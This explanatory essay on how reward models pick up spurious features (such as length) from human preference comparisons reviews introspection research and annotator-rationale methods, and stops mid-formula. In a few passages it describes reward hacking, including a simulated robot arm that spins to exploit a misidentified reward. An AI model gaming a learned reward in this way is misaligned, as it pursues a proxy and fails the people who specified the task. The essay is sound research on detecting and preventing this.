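# Specifying what evidence a model should ignore when people cannot say it

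## What it means to tell a model to ignore something

Machine learning models learn from examples that people have judged. A person labels a photograph "cow", or marks one of two answers to a question as better, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match such judgments. The person who wrote "cow" ignored nearly everything in the photograph, including the weather, the camera and the colour of the field. The model receives the whole photograph and the label, but no indication of which parts mattered. Researchers study the resulting errors under the names spurious correlations, shortcut learning or causal confusion. Part of their work is finding ways to supply the missing information, which is hardest when the people who made the judgments cannot say what they ignored.

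A *feature* is any property of an input that a model's output could depend on, whether or not people have a word for it. Grass in a photograph is a feature, and so is a pixel pattern that nobody has noticed. A *label* is the answer a person attaches to an example. An *irrelevant feature* is one that should not affect the output in the case at hand. An irrelevant feature that still predicts the label in the training data is *spurious*.

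Bell and Wang (2024) repeat a standard example in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Camels are mostly photographed in deserts and cows in pastures, so a model can learn to tell them apart by background colour. It will then label a cow on sand a camel. Such a change between training and use in how features occur together is called a *distribution shift*. He (2022) gives a similar example with six film reviews in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a talk on language models. All three positive reviews end in an exclamation mark, and none of the negative ones do. The rules "positive if it ends in an exclamation mark" and "positive if the writer recommends the film" fit these reviews equally well, but the first would label "Complete waste of two hours of my time!" as positive.

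### From comparisons to a reward

Much of what developers want from a language model has no correct label. Nobody can write down the one right reply to a person panicking about a presentation, but most people can say which of two replies is better. A *preference pair* is two replies, one of which a person has marked as better.

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model, called the *policy* in this step, to produce responses that score high. The method is now one of several stages in training a language model, and it largely shapes style and subtler preferences. Lambert traces its origin to "the often inexpressible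 nature of an individual's preferences" and calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective".

Scores turn into predicted choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training uses the formula in reverse to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a comparison carries at most one bit of information and leaves many explanations of the choice open.

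### Accuracy and length

A reward with two features is enough to show the trouble. Let

reward = a × accuracy + b × length,

where training has to find the weights a and b. A unit of accuracy might be one more correct fact, and a unit of length a hundred words. Suppose that in every training pair the better answer is one unit more accurate and also one unit longer, and that 88% of annotators prefer it. The score difference in every pair is then a + b, and the formula yields 88% when a + b is about 2.

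The data determine only that. Suppose a new pair in which the more accurate answer is one unit more accurate, as before, but two units shorter. Its score minus the other answer's is a − 2b.

| Weights | Predicted share preferring the better answer in training | Score difference in the new pair | Predicted share preferring the accurate answer there |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 88% | 2 | 88% |
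| a = 1, b = 1 | 88% | −1 | 27% |
| a = 0, b = 2 | 88% | −4 | 2% |

All three rows fit the training data perfectly, but the even split, a = b = 1, gives the wrong answer the higher score in the new pair. Infinitely many other weights lie on the same line and fit equally well. Bell and Wang say that, in machine learning generally, infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set without error, and developers have only limited control over which one the training procedure produces.

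The even split arises naturally when training starts at a = b = 0. The two answers in each pair differ by the same amount on both features, so every pair moves both weights equally, and they rise together until each reaches 1. If length is measured in smaller units, so that the better answer is ten units longer instead of one, the same procedure ends with length supplying 99% of the score difference. The balance between accuracy and length therefore depends on the unit used to measure length.

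Hwang and colleagues give a physical example of the same problem. A robot arm should pick up a box large enough to store toys, and every training comparison pairs a large red box with a small blue one. A reward model can reach zero training error by using colour alone, and may then favour a small red box over a large blue one.

Training a policy on the reward makes the problem worse. If the policy earns a point per hundred words, training favors responses longer than any the annotators compared, so optimization itself produces the distribution shift. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) observed this general pattern in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Optimizing a misidentified reward drove the policy away from the reward's training data, and the learned reward was high while the true reward was low.

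### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The obvious remedy is to collect more comparisons. With n pairs like those above, the quantity that training maximizes is

n × [0.88 log σ(a + b) + 0.12 log σ(−(a + b))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The data depend on the weights only through their sum, a + b. A hundred pairs determine that sum to within about 0.3 (one standard error), and ten thousand to within about 0.03. Even a million pairs would constrain the difference a − b no more than one pair does.

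In real data, the better answer will sometimes be the shorter one. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse the case where features are correlated, but never perfectly. They study Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and assume that scores are linear in the features and that score differences stay small. They show that even with unlimited data, training "generically" puts nonzero weight on spurious features, in two ways. Preferred answers may be longer on average than rejected ones, or length may correlate with accuracy and receive some of the weight that should go to accuracy.

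The word "generically" allows for an exception. If annotators chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, based on accuracy alone, and length varied at least partly independently of accuracy, the two contributions would cancel and enough data would bring b to zero. So the theorem applies when the fitted formula is somewhat wrong about how people choose, which it probably always is. The experiments are consistent with this. In a post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the same researchers report that a neural network trained on ordinary preference pairs was right about 25% of the time once they reversed the correlations, and that its accuracy stayed there as they increased the training data from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

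Determining a and b in the two-feature example requires information that the original comparisons do not contain. A developer can declare that b = 0, after which a has to be 2. Or annotators can judge two equally accurate answers of different lengths to be equally good, which also forces b to be 0. Each of these is an *exclusion*, a specification, in whatever form, that some feature should not affect the output. The aim of an exclusion is *invariance*, which means that the output stays the same when that feature changes.

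### What "irrelevant" can mean

"Irrelevant" is a nearly simple idea for length, but less so for other features. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) notes that researchers often invoke spurious correlations without formally defining them, though the intuition is clear enough: such features are useful in training but unreliable in general. Features can fit this description for quite different reasons, which call for different instructions to the model.

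Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish between spurious features using two counterfactual probabilities. A feature's *probability of necessity* is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, the label changes when the feature is replaced with something else that fits the context. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that, in an example with neither, the label appears when the feature is added.

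In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the probabilities that the director's name is necessary and that it is sufficient for the label are both about zero. The name has no causal link to the label, even if famous directors get more praise in the training data, so a model should be invariant to it. The word "not" is different. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". If "not" is blanked out, nobody can tell what the label should be. Yet many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything, so the word is necessary here but not sufficient. Researchers had been calling both kinds of feature spurious, but a model told to ignore "not" would be unable to do the task.

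Joshi and colleagues tested this on a large collection of sentence pairs, labelled according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added a double exclamation mark, mostly to "neither" examples, as a feature with no bearing on the label, and used word overlap between the two sentences as a necessary feature. In one experiment they balanced the training data so that the feature no longer predicted the label, trained on examples that had the feature and tested on examples without it. Accuracy barely changed for the exclamation marks but dropped badly for word overlap, especially where the first sentence implied the second. In another experiment they removed each feature from the model's internal representation. Removing the punctuation reduced accuracy only a little, while removing overlap reduced it a lot, because the model needs overlap in combination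 with other features. Asking a model to be invariant to a necessary feature is therefore a mistake, and the useful instruction is "do not rely on this alone".

Some features are relevant only in certain contexts. The title *Titanic* normally has no bearing on whether a review is favourable, but it does when the review calls another film about as good as *Titanic*. Similarly, length should not count in general, but it should count a great deal when the user has asked for one sentence.

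In statistics a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but machine learning researchers rarely use that test. Bell and Wang coded 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in only 12 of them, or 4%. Researchers instead gave practical reasons for objecting to a correlation, often more than one per paper. The most common reason, given in 44% of papers, was that the correlation would not generalize to new data. Others were that it had nothing to do with the task (36%), that it was harmful (28%), and that a human doing the task would not use it (18%).

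These grounds can conflict. In an earlier draft, *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang consider software that screens résumés. A developer might want it to judge candidates as a good recruiter would, but recruiters have prejudices, so the software can do well on human-likeness and badly on harm. The grounds also conflict over length in the reward example. Length does not make an answer correct, and its correlation with accuracy may well not hold in use. But if annotators do like longer answers, which the 88% figure cannot settle, a model that rewards length accurately reflects their preferences.

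Moya and colleagues define spuriousness from the developer's point of view. They call a feature spurious because it *should* not determine behaviour in use, whether or not it can sway annotators. Their proofs, however, assume that it does not sway them. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what developers or users intend. That seems right, and it means that no analysis of the training set can determine by itself which features a model should ignore.

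### When nobody can name the feature

Writing b = 0 is easy because length has a name and a weight of its own. Researchers can do something comparable in a large model when they can describe the feature, even roughly. He reports one such method, which trains a first model on the suspect feature alone, then trains a second to account for whatever the first leaves unexplained. The method helped more when the feature was better described. On test sentences where word overlap misleads, the standard model scored 36.4 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Crude descriptions of the suspect feature raised the score to about 48. Features written by hand to capture the overlap raised it to 57.7, but lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences by about three points.

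He contrasts this with the usual situation, in which researchers do not know the spurious features, there are many of them, and some may be necessary for the task. According to the post on tie training, policies could likewise, in principle, track far too many such features for anyone to list. Developers cannot count on asking the annotators either, because much of what annotators do is *tacit judgment*, meaning that they judge reliably without being able to say what they base their judgments on. What they disregarded may be even harder to report.

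People who can't name a feature can still, for example, underline the words that decided their choice or call two answers equally good. The question is whether acts like these can exclude the feature, as b = 0 excludes length.

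## How well people can report what they disregard

The easiest way to find out what an annotator ignored is to ask, but psychologists have argued for half a century about how much to trust the answer. The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that "we can know more than we can tell". Recognizing a friend's face in a crowd is a tacit judgment of this kind, because most people can do it but few could describe the face well enough for a stranger to pick it out. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, agreed with Polanyi and added that people readily give explanations for their judgments that may have little to do with what influenced them.

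### The stockings experiment

Nisbett and Wilson's best-known evidence comes from a mock consumer survey. Passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, said which pair was the best quality and explained why. The 52 participants chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when asked directly whether it could have mattered. The researchers found the effect by accident, after failing to influence choices through the smell of the garments.

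Their explanation is that people do not observe the causes of their judgments but ask themselves, in effect, what would plausibly cause such a judgment. Knit and sheerness sound like reasons for liking stockings, while position on a table does not. If this is right, people's reports should be accurate when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible. The reports should also be no more accurate than an outsider's guesses, since the outsider has the same ideas about what is plausible.

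Nisbett tested both predictions with Nancy Bellows. Participants read a job applicant's file in which five facts varied, including her academic record, her looks and whether the participant expected to meet her. They rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the file guessed the effects from a one-line description of each fact. For intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the reports correlated −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the guesses were about as inaccurate. People know that grades bear on intelligence, but few suspect that expecting to meet someone makes her seem nicer. The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only five facts. The margin of error around 0.14, for example,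 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91.

People also report being influenced by things they ignored, which matters more for exclusions. In another of the experiments, students rated a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on the ratings, yet 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of theirs. Other students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased it. Similarly, an annotator who says typos counted against an answer may be reporting the effect typos normally have.

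Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly. Their experiments show that people's reports of what influenced them are often wrong, but do not measure how often such reports are right in ordinary work.

*Telling Just What We Know (2025)*, a philosophical re-reading of the stockings case, objects that sceptics ask people about the causes of a decision process, when introspection concerns the process itself, and that they treat reasoning and remembering after the event as introspection. Nisbett and Wilson's own guess about the stockings gives this objection some support. They suggest that people may have looked from left to right and put off choosing until late, as shoppers do. Someone who did that could describe it truthfully and still sincerely deny that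 position mattered to her. But this defence of introspection is little help to a developer, because the preference for the right-hand pair would be in the training data however it arose, and a model could learn it.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The dispute later stalled. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) write in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that comparisons between participants and observers mixed too many influences to settle it, and that psychologists had no agreed example of a genuine introspective report to compare with the doubtful ones. They responded by creating cases in which the stated reason could not have been the original one.

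Researchers showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used a card trick to swap the photographs, then asked participants why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps in the first experiment and 27.5% in a second, which had 80 participants. The researchers call the effect *choice blindness*. Explaining choices they had not made, one participant said "I like big eyes" and another said that the woman looked kind and resembled a good friend.

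Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 of real ones, using word counts and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning, and found very few differences. In the first experiment, independent raters had judged both kinds of explanation equally emotional, specific and certain.

This does not prove that the explanations of real choices were false. Participants in the second experiment had four seconds for each pair, and some of their preferences were presumably weak. But people can sincerely give detailed reasons that cite features that did not influence their choice. Annotators who write a rationale after choosing an answer, with the answer still on the screen, could find something in it to praise even if that was not why they chose it.

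### Comparing stated weights with fitted weights

Psychologists can also work out the weights from the judgments themselves. This is called *policy capturing*, where "policy" means a person's way of weighing information and has nothing to do with a trained model. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, applied it to British family doctors. Each doctor read descriptions of a hundred or more imaginary patients and said, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely he or she would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. Each description gave thirteen items of information, such as whether the patient smoked. Regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the doctor's answers:

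judgment = w₀ + w₁ × item₁ + … + w₁₃ × item₁₃ + error.

The doctor separately rates how important each item was, and the researcher compares these ratings with the fitted weights.

The calculation resembles fitting a reward model, except that Harries constructed the patients so that the items varied almost independently, unlike accuracy and length in the earlier example. A hundred cases therefore give a fair estimate of all thirteen weights, provided the researcher has listed the right items.

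Stated and fitted weights correlated at roughly 0.65 to 0.7 for decisions about cholesterol and migraine drugs. Harries notes that this can be read as evidence of insight, because it is well above zero, or of poor insight, because it is well below one. The errors tended to be overestimates. According to the fitted weights, about four items influenced the average doctor, but the doctors overrated several of the others. Earlier studies had found the same. In one, people judged cases from four items of information, and 98% said they had used all four, but according to the fitted weights only 26% had. People in these studies almost never gave an item a weight of zero, which they would need to do to say that it should be excluded.

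Some of this mismatch may come from measurement. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a mismatch can come from the statistics or from how researchers elicit the stated weights, and need not mean that people lack insight. Harries counted an item as used only if its fitted weight differed significantly from zero. With a hundred cases, thirteen items and a regression that explains 70% of the variation, an item with a small but real weight (0.1 in standardised units) would fail that test more often than not, and a doctor who correctly said it mattered a little would then appear to be wrong.

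*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions (2000)* offers another explanation, concluding that doctors may know how much they attended to each piece of information, rather than how much it influenced them. When Harries made thirty doctors uncover the items one at a time, their importance ratings resembled what they chose to look at more than what affected their decisions. It is also possible that doctors look at what they think a good doctor should consider, and rate the same things as important. Their stated weights agreed with one another more than their fitted weights did, as one would expect if they were partly reciting their medical training.

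Reilly and Doherty suspected that people know their own weights better than they can state them, so they tested whether people could recognize them. They had students judge job offers in a 1989 study and possible room-mates in a 1992 study, *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*. The students then tried to pick out their own fitted weights from those of all the other participants. Harries reports that they succeeded far more often than chance. They did best when the room-mate descriptions contained twelve unrelated items, the condition in which students' judgments differed most from one another.

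Harries repeated the test with 32 doctors about ten months after they had made their judgments. Each doctor saw twelve bar charts of weights, including their own, and had three guesses at which was theirs, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Decision | Found own fitted weights | Found own stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drug | 17 of 30 (57%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Migraine drug | 12 of 30 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

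These results are well above chance, but they do not show that recognition draws on knowledge people cannot state. A doctor with only a rough idea of the weights he or she would have stated could pick the closest chart and often be right. Doctors whose stated weights matched their fitted ones were not significantly better at finding their own chart, which neither explanation accounts for well. The test also depends on how much people differ. Doctors agreed more about migraine, and found it harder to tell their own migraine weights from a colleague's.

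### When the features are listed

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, report much better self-knowledge. Their five studies had 1,144 American participants. In three of them, 723 people each made a hundred choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table listed nine features of each option, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. Afterwards, participants said how much they had cared about each feature and which of several shortcuts they had used.

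Much of the earlier research assumed that everyone chooses by adding up weighted features. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of shortcuts to each person's choices, such as going by one feature alone or giving equal weight to every feature considered. Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum, so the older assumption would have made many accurate reports look wrong.

The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without the single-feature participants, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Leaving out the features that people said they had ignored barely changed the correlations, so participants knew more than which features they had ignored. Most of those who relied on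 one feature could also say which it was, and so in effect knew that the other eight had not counted. Participants reported their shortcuts less accurately, with between 35% and 47% describing their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

The other two studies tested whether an outsider could do as well. Each of 421 observers saw all the choices of one earlier participant and earned a bonus for inferring that person's weights correctly. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. This test was harder for the participants than the one in Nisbett and Bellows, where observers saw none of the participants' judgments. For choices of this kind, people know something about themselves that an outsider cannot work out.

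The advantage need not come from introspection, since people may just remember that they have always hated small homes. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because experience of choosing homes or films did not predict accuracy. The source of an accurate report matters less to a developer than how much accuracy varied between people, from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the tests or questionnaires, including one on self-reflection, predicted who would be accurate, so a developer could not easily select reliable annotators.

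The results surprised specialists. 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. The specialists may have had messier decisions in mind. Morris and colleagues caution that real choices seldom come as tables of features, and that influences may be harder to notice when nobody lists them. The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

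### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the experiments are sorted by whether someone listed the feature for the participants and whether the feature was a plausible reason for the judgment.

| What people reported on | Listed during the task? | Plausible reason? | How accurate the reports were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine features of a home | Yes | Yes | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.86 |
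| Thirteen facts about a patient | Yes | Mostly | Correlation of about 0.65 to 0.7, with unused facts overrated |
| Noise during a film | No | Yes | 55% reported an effect that did not exist |
| Position of stockings | No | No | Virtually everyone denied a large effect |

Listing a feature draws attention to it and gives people a word for it. People then tend to report using the features they think ought to matter, which makes their reports more accurate when they do judge that way and less accurate when they don't. The doctors may have claimed to use so many features because they had been taught that those features ought to matter. Someone choosing a home hasn't been taught what ought to matter, and can admit to caring only about the size.

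Comparing two chatbot answers is mostly unlike choosing from a table. The features aren't listed, and some likely influences, such as which answer appears first, seem as implausible as the position of a stocking. Developers therefore probably can't expect people's reports to be much more accurate than Morris and colleagues found.

### Three ways of being unable to say

An annotator may fail to report an irrelevant feature for different reasons, and these call for different remedies.

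Sometimes a person can recognise a feature that should be ignored but cannot name it unprompted. An annotator asked what should not count may never think of the way some answers begin by restating the question, but may agree at once that it should not count when someone points it out. The candidates then have to come from another source, such as a search through the features inside a trained model. The recognition experiments support this only in part, because the students and doctors recognised patterns of weights on items that already had names, which is easier than recognising a feature they had never put into words.

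In the stockings experiment, participants could name a stocking's position but did not know that it had affected their choices. Their denials were false as accounts of what had influenced them, but would have worked as an exclusion, because position has no bearing on quality. An exclusion is about what *should* count, so an annotator can be wrong about what influenced a past choice and still give the right instruction. For the same reason, asking participants which features should matter would have produced a better instruction than asking which ones did. But nobody volunteered position, so someone has to suspect it, change it to see whether the choices change, and then ask about it.

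Finally, a person may have *no concept of the feature*. Nisbett and Wilson describe a similar case, in which people judge one another partly by posture, gaze and tone of voice but have few words for them. A pixel pattern that nobody has noticed is a clearer example. None of these experiments could test such a case, because a researcher needs a concept of a feature to vary it or put it in a table. Neither asking nor a longer list will help here, but the annotator can still judge whole examples, for instance by calling two answers equally good.

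## Learning from annotator rationales

A *rationale* is the part of an input that an annotator highlights, or the short reason they write, to explain a label. Someone who labels a film review positive might highlight "the romance was enchanting", and someone comparing two chatbot answers might write "this one has fewer mistakes". Giving a reason also suggests that nothing else mattered much. Rationales are attractive here because that suggestion covers even features the annotator has no word for. But it relies on the inference that anything not mentioned is irrelevant, which is often wrong.

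### Deleting the highlighted words

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with 2,000 film reviews, half of them favourable. One of the researchers read 1,800 of them and highlighted phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, usually eight or nine per review. For each phrase, the researchers then made a contrast copy of the review with that phrase deleted.

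Their classifier gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A positive total means a favourable review. Write w·x for the total of review x, w·v for the total of its contrast copy v, and let y be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. Ordinary training of this kind requires

y (w·x) ≥ 1,

which puts each review on the correct side with some room to spare. Zaidan and colleagues added

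y (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ.

The classifier's confidence must be lower on the copy than on the original, by a margin of at least μ. Because real data are noisy, training allows violations of either rule but penalizes them.

With 1,600 training reviews, the rationales raised accuracy on unseen reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Rationales for only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. Highlighting roughly doubled the time most annotators needed per review.

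A review and its copy differ only in the highlighted words, so the added rule concerns only the weights of those words. It makes the marked text count but does not directly stop the unmarked text from counting. In the accuracy-and-length example, suppose annotators say they preferred the better answer for its extra correct fact. Deleting the fact must then lower the score by at least μ, so a ≥ μ. The comparisons still fix a + b at 2, so b can be anything up to 2 − μ. If μ is 1, the even split a = b = 1 still passes, and the rationale has changed nothing. μ must exceed 4/3 to guarantee that the accurate but shorter answer wins in the new pair. Zaidan and colleagues chose μ by accuracy on held-out reviews, but in the example, held-out pairs of the same kind would not help to choose it.

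Zaidan and colleagues also checked whether the unmarked text was irrelevant. They trained one ordinary classifier on reviews without the highlighted phrases and another on the phrases alone. Both did worse than a classifier trained on whole reviews. The one trained on the phrases alone did worst, perhaps partly because it was tested on whole reviews, which looked nothing like its training data. Still, the unmarked text clearly contained useful evidence. The guidelines told annotators that they need not mark everything and could skim the plot summaries, so they sometimes left relevant text unmarked. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, therefore built a statistical model of how a particular annotator chooses what to highlight, which allows for relevant phrases she passed over.

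### Penalising what should not count

A more direct approach is to mark the irrelevant parts and penalise the model for using them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this with the model's *input gradient*, which measures how much the output changes when one input number changes slightly. An annotator fills in a mask A, where A_nd = 1 means that input d should not matter in example n. Training then minimizes

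L = −Σₙ Σₖ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

Here ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives to answer k, y_nk is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the θᵢ are the model's weights. The first term rewards correct answers, the second penalises sensitivity to masked inputs, and the last keeps the weights small. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients for irrelevant inputs because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients for relevant inputs should be.

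One test of the penalty used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. A network trained without the penalty scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. With the penalty applied to the squares, the network did as well as one trained on clean images, which scored about 96%.

In the accuracy-and-length example, applying the penalty directly to the score gives λ₁b². Moving weight from length to accuracy doesn't worsen the fit, so any positive λ₁ leads to a = 2 and b = 0. In a real model, reducing the penalty can worsen the fit, so the size of λ₁ matters. Ross and colleagues advise against choosing λ₁ by validation accuracy when the validation data have the same misleading feature as the training data, and suggest making the first two terms of the loss roughly equal in size.

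Someone has to fill in the mask, which is easy for a grey square but hard for individual pixels, because they mean nothing to an annotator. A developer could mask everything the annotator left unmarked, but in the film reviews this would have penalised the model for using real evidence. Ross and colleagues also tried a method that needs no mask at the start. They trained a model, masked the inputs it relied on most, trained another, and repeated the process to produce several models for an expert to choose from. On the digits, the second model already matched the clean baseline. This method suits an expert who can recognise a bad reason but would not have thought to name it beforehand.

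### Why the gains are often small

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) say that attempts to train models on rationales have generally failed to improve accuracy significantly, and they investigate why. Their clearest results come from MultiRC, a reading test in which a model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true. People had marked the two to four sentences needed to decide.

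BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 68% with the whole passage and 74% with only the sentences people had marked as rationales, so the rationales did point to useful text. But with only those sentences, the model answered 26% of the examples wrongly, and it had answered about a quarter of those correctly with the full passage. These figures imply that using only the rationales changed about 13% of all answers from wrong to right and about 7% from right to wrong.

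Some rationales leave out too much. For the claim that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros., the human rationale in one fact-checking dataset omitted the statement that Legendary belongs to the Wanda Group. A person may fill such a gap without noticing. Carton and colleagues found that dropping marked words at random reduced accuracy much more than adding the same number of unmarked ones.

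Training a model to reproduce the human rationales and then answer from them alone gave 67.0% on MultiRC, slightly below the baseline. The best of 72 variants reached 71.2%, three points above the baseline. It penalised missing a word the annotators had marked more than including an unmarked one, selected whole sentences, and tagged the other text as unimportant instead of hiding it. It selected 78% of the marked text, but less than half of what it selected was marked. The best variants gained about one point on the fact-checking data and an insignificant 0.4 points on a third dataset.

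These changes helped mostly by weakening the exclusion, which casts doubt on reading "unmarked" as "irrelevant". However, Carton and colleagues tested on data like the training data, where a spurious feature still predicts the label. Excluding the feature there can't be expected to raise accuracy much, and may lower it. The digits experiment showed a large gain because the shade of the square stopped being informative.

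More recent results are also mixed. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that training language models with rationales sometimes made them perform worse and sometimes made them more reliable, depending on how hard the task was. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews earlier attempts with uneven results, including one that used eye-tracking data and mostly found no improvement.

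Eye tracking is appealing because annotators don't have to put their reasons into words, and Zaidan and colleagues earlier suggested it as a cheap way to collect rationales. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how annotators read the two responses in a preference pair. But people look at things that do not affect their decisions, as Harries's doctors did, so reading time is a doubtful guide to which evidence should count.

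### Reasons that differ between annotators

Pooling rationales assumes that annotators mean the same thing by them. In the film reviews, one annotator highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as praise, and another highlighted part of it as criticism. Annotators can also agree on a label for different reasons, in which case their rationales imply that the model should ignore different evidence.

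*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) models each annotator separately. Four annotators labelled 488 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label in one sentence. The system predicts each annotator's labels and generates an explanation in that annotator's style. It scored 93.9 on macro-F1, an average of accuracy-like scores across the labels, compared with 70.5 for an earlier model without explanations.

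It is hard to credit the explanations with that jump. In the better version, Sarumi and colleagues froze the part that predicts labels before training the part that explains them, so learning to explain could not have improved the predictions by changing that part. The test set also had only 50 sentence pairs, and they ran no significance tests. It is also unclear what a model learns from one person's explanations. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) measures habits such as reusing words from the input or favouring certain connectives, which can identify an annotator without revealing what evidence she relied on.

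### Adding reasons to preferences

Preference pairs need rationales more than labels do. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), simple comparisons recovered known differences in quality better than scoring against expert-written rubrics, and took less than half the time. But by one estimate, about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length.

Tien and colleagues showed that a reward model can look accurate and still go badly wrong. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 preference pairs each, then trained policies on both the learned and the true rewards.

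| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Policy's success with the learned reward | Policy's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement had been slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the policy could spin the arm far faster than anything the reward model had seen. Removing joint angles and speeds, which had no bearing on the true reward, greatly improved the policy. It did not help in the feeding task, where the reward model had learned that the spoon should move backwards towards the face and kept rewarding that movement after the spoon had passed the patient's head. Excluding inputs could not have fixed this error, because the reward model needed to use the spoon's position.

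In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) make training data from the features people don't mention. They ask a person which of two options they prefer and which features mattered, and treat every other feature as irrelevant to that choice. They then create new examples by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keeping the preference the same.

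This settles the accuracy-and-length example. Suppose the annotators mention only accuracy. Swapping the lengths creates a pair that nobody judged, in which the better answer is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter, and the same 88% is assumed to prefer it. The original pairs require a + b = 2. The swapped pairs supply the missing equation, a − b = 2, so a = 2 and b = 0.

Peng and colleagues distinguish between a feature that never matters and one that did not matter in this comparison. They make the second, more cautious assumption, so they exchange only the values found in the pair. This suits a feature like length, which matters in some contexts. In their experiments the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, especially when few features mattered. In their study with people, however, they gave the 36 participants the reward function and taught them to calculate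 scores from it, so the participants knew exactly which features counted. The method also needs a list of features whose values someone can swap. They note that swapping values may be difficult in text, for example with toxicity.

### Splitting a behaviour along the stated reason

Hwang and colleagues dispense with the list. Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a robot's behaviour, the task and the stated reason as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that can be treated as arrows in the same space. Let φ be the arrow for the behaviour, t for the task and ψ for the reason. A fixed language model produces t and ψ, and training adjusts only how behaviours become arrows. The reward is φ·t. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

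φ∥ = [(φ·ψ) / ‖ψ‖²] ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·t and r⊥ = φ⊥·t. If a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B, the stricter version of the method minimizes the sum of three losses, with weights on the last two:

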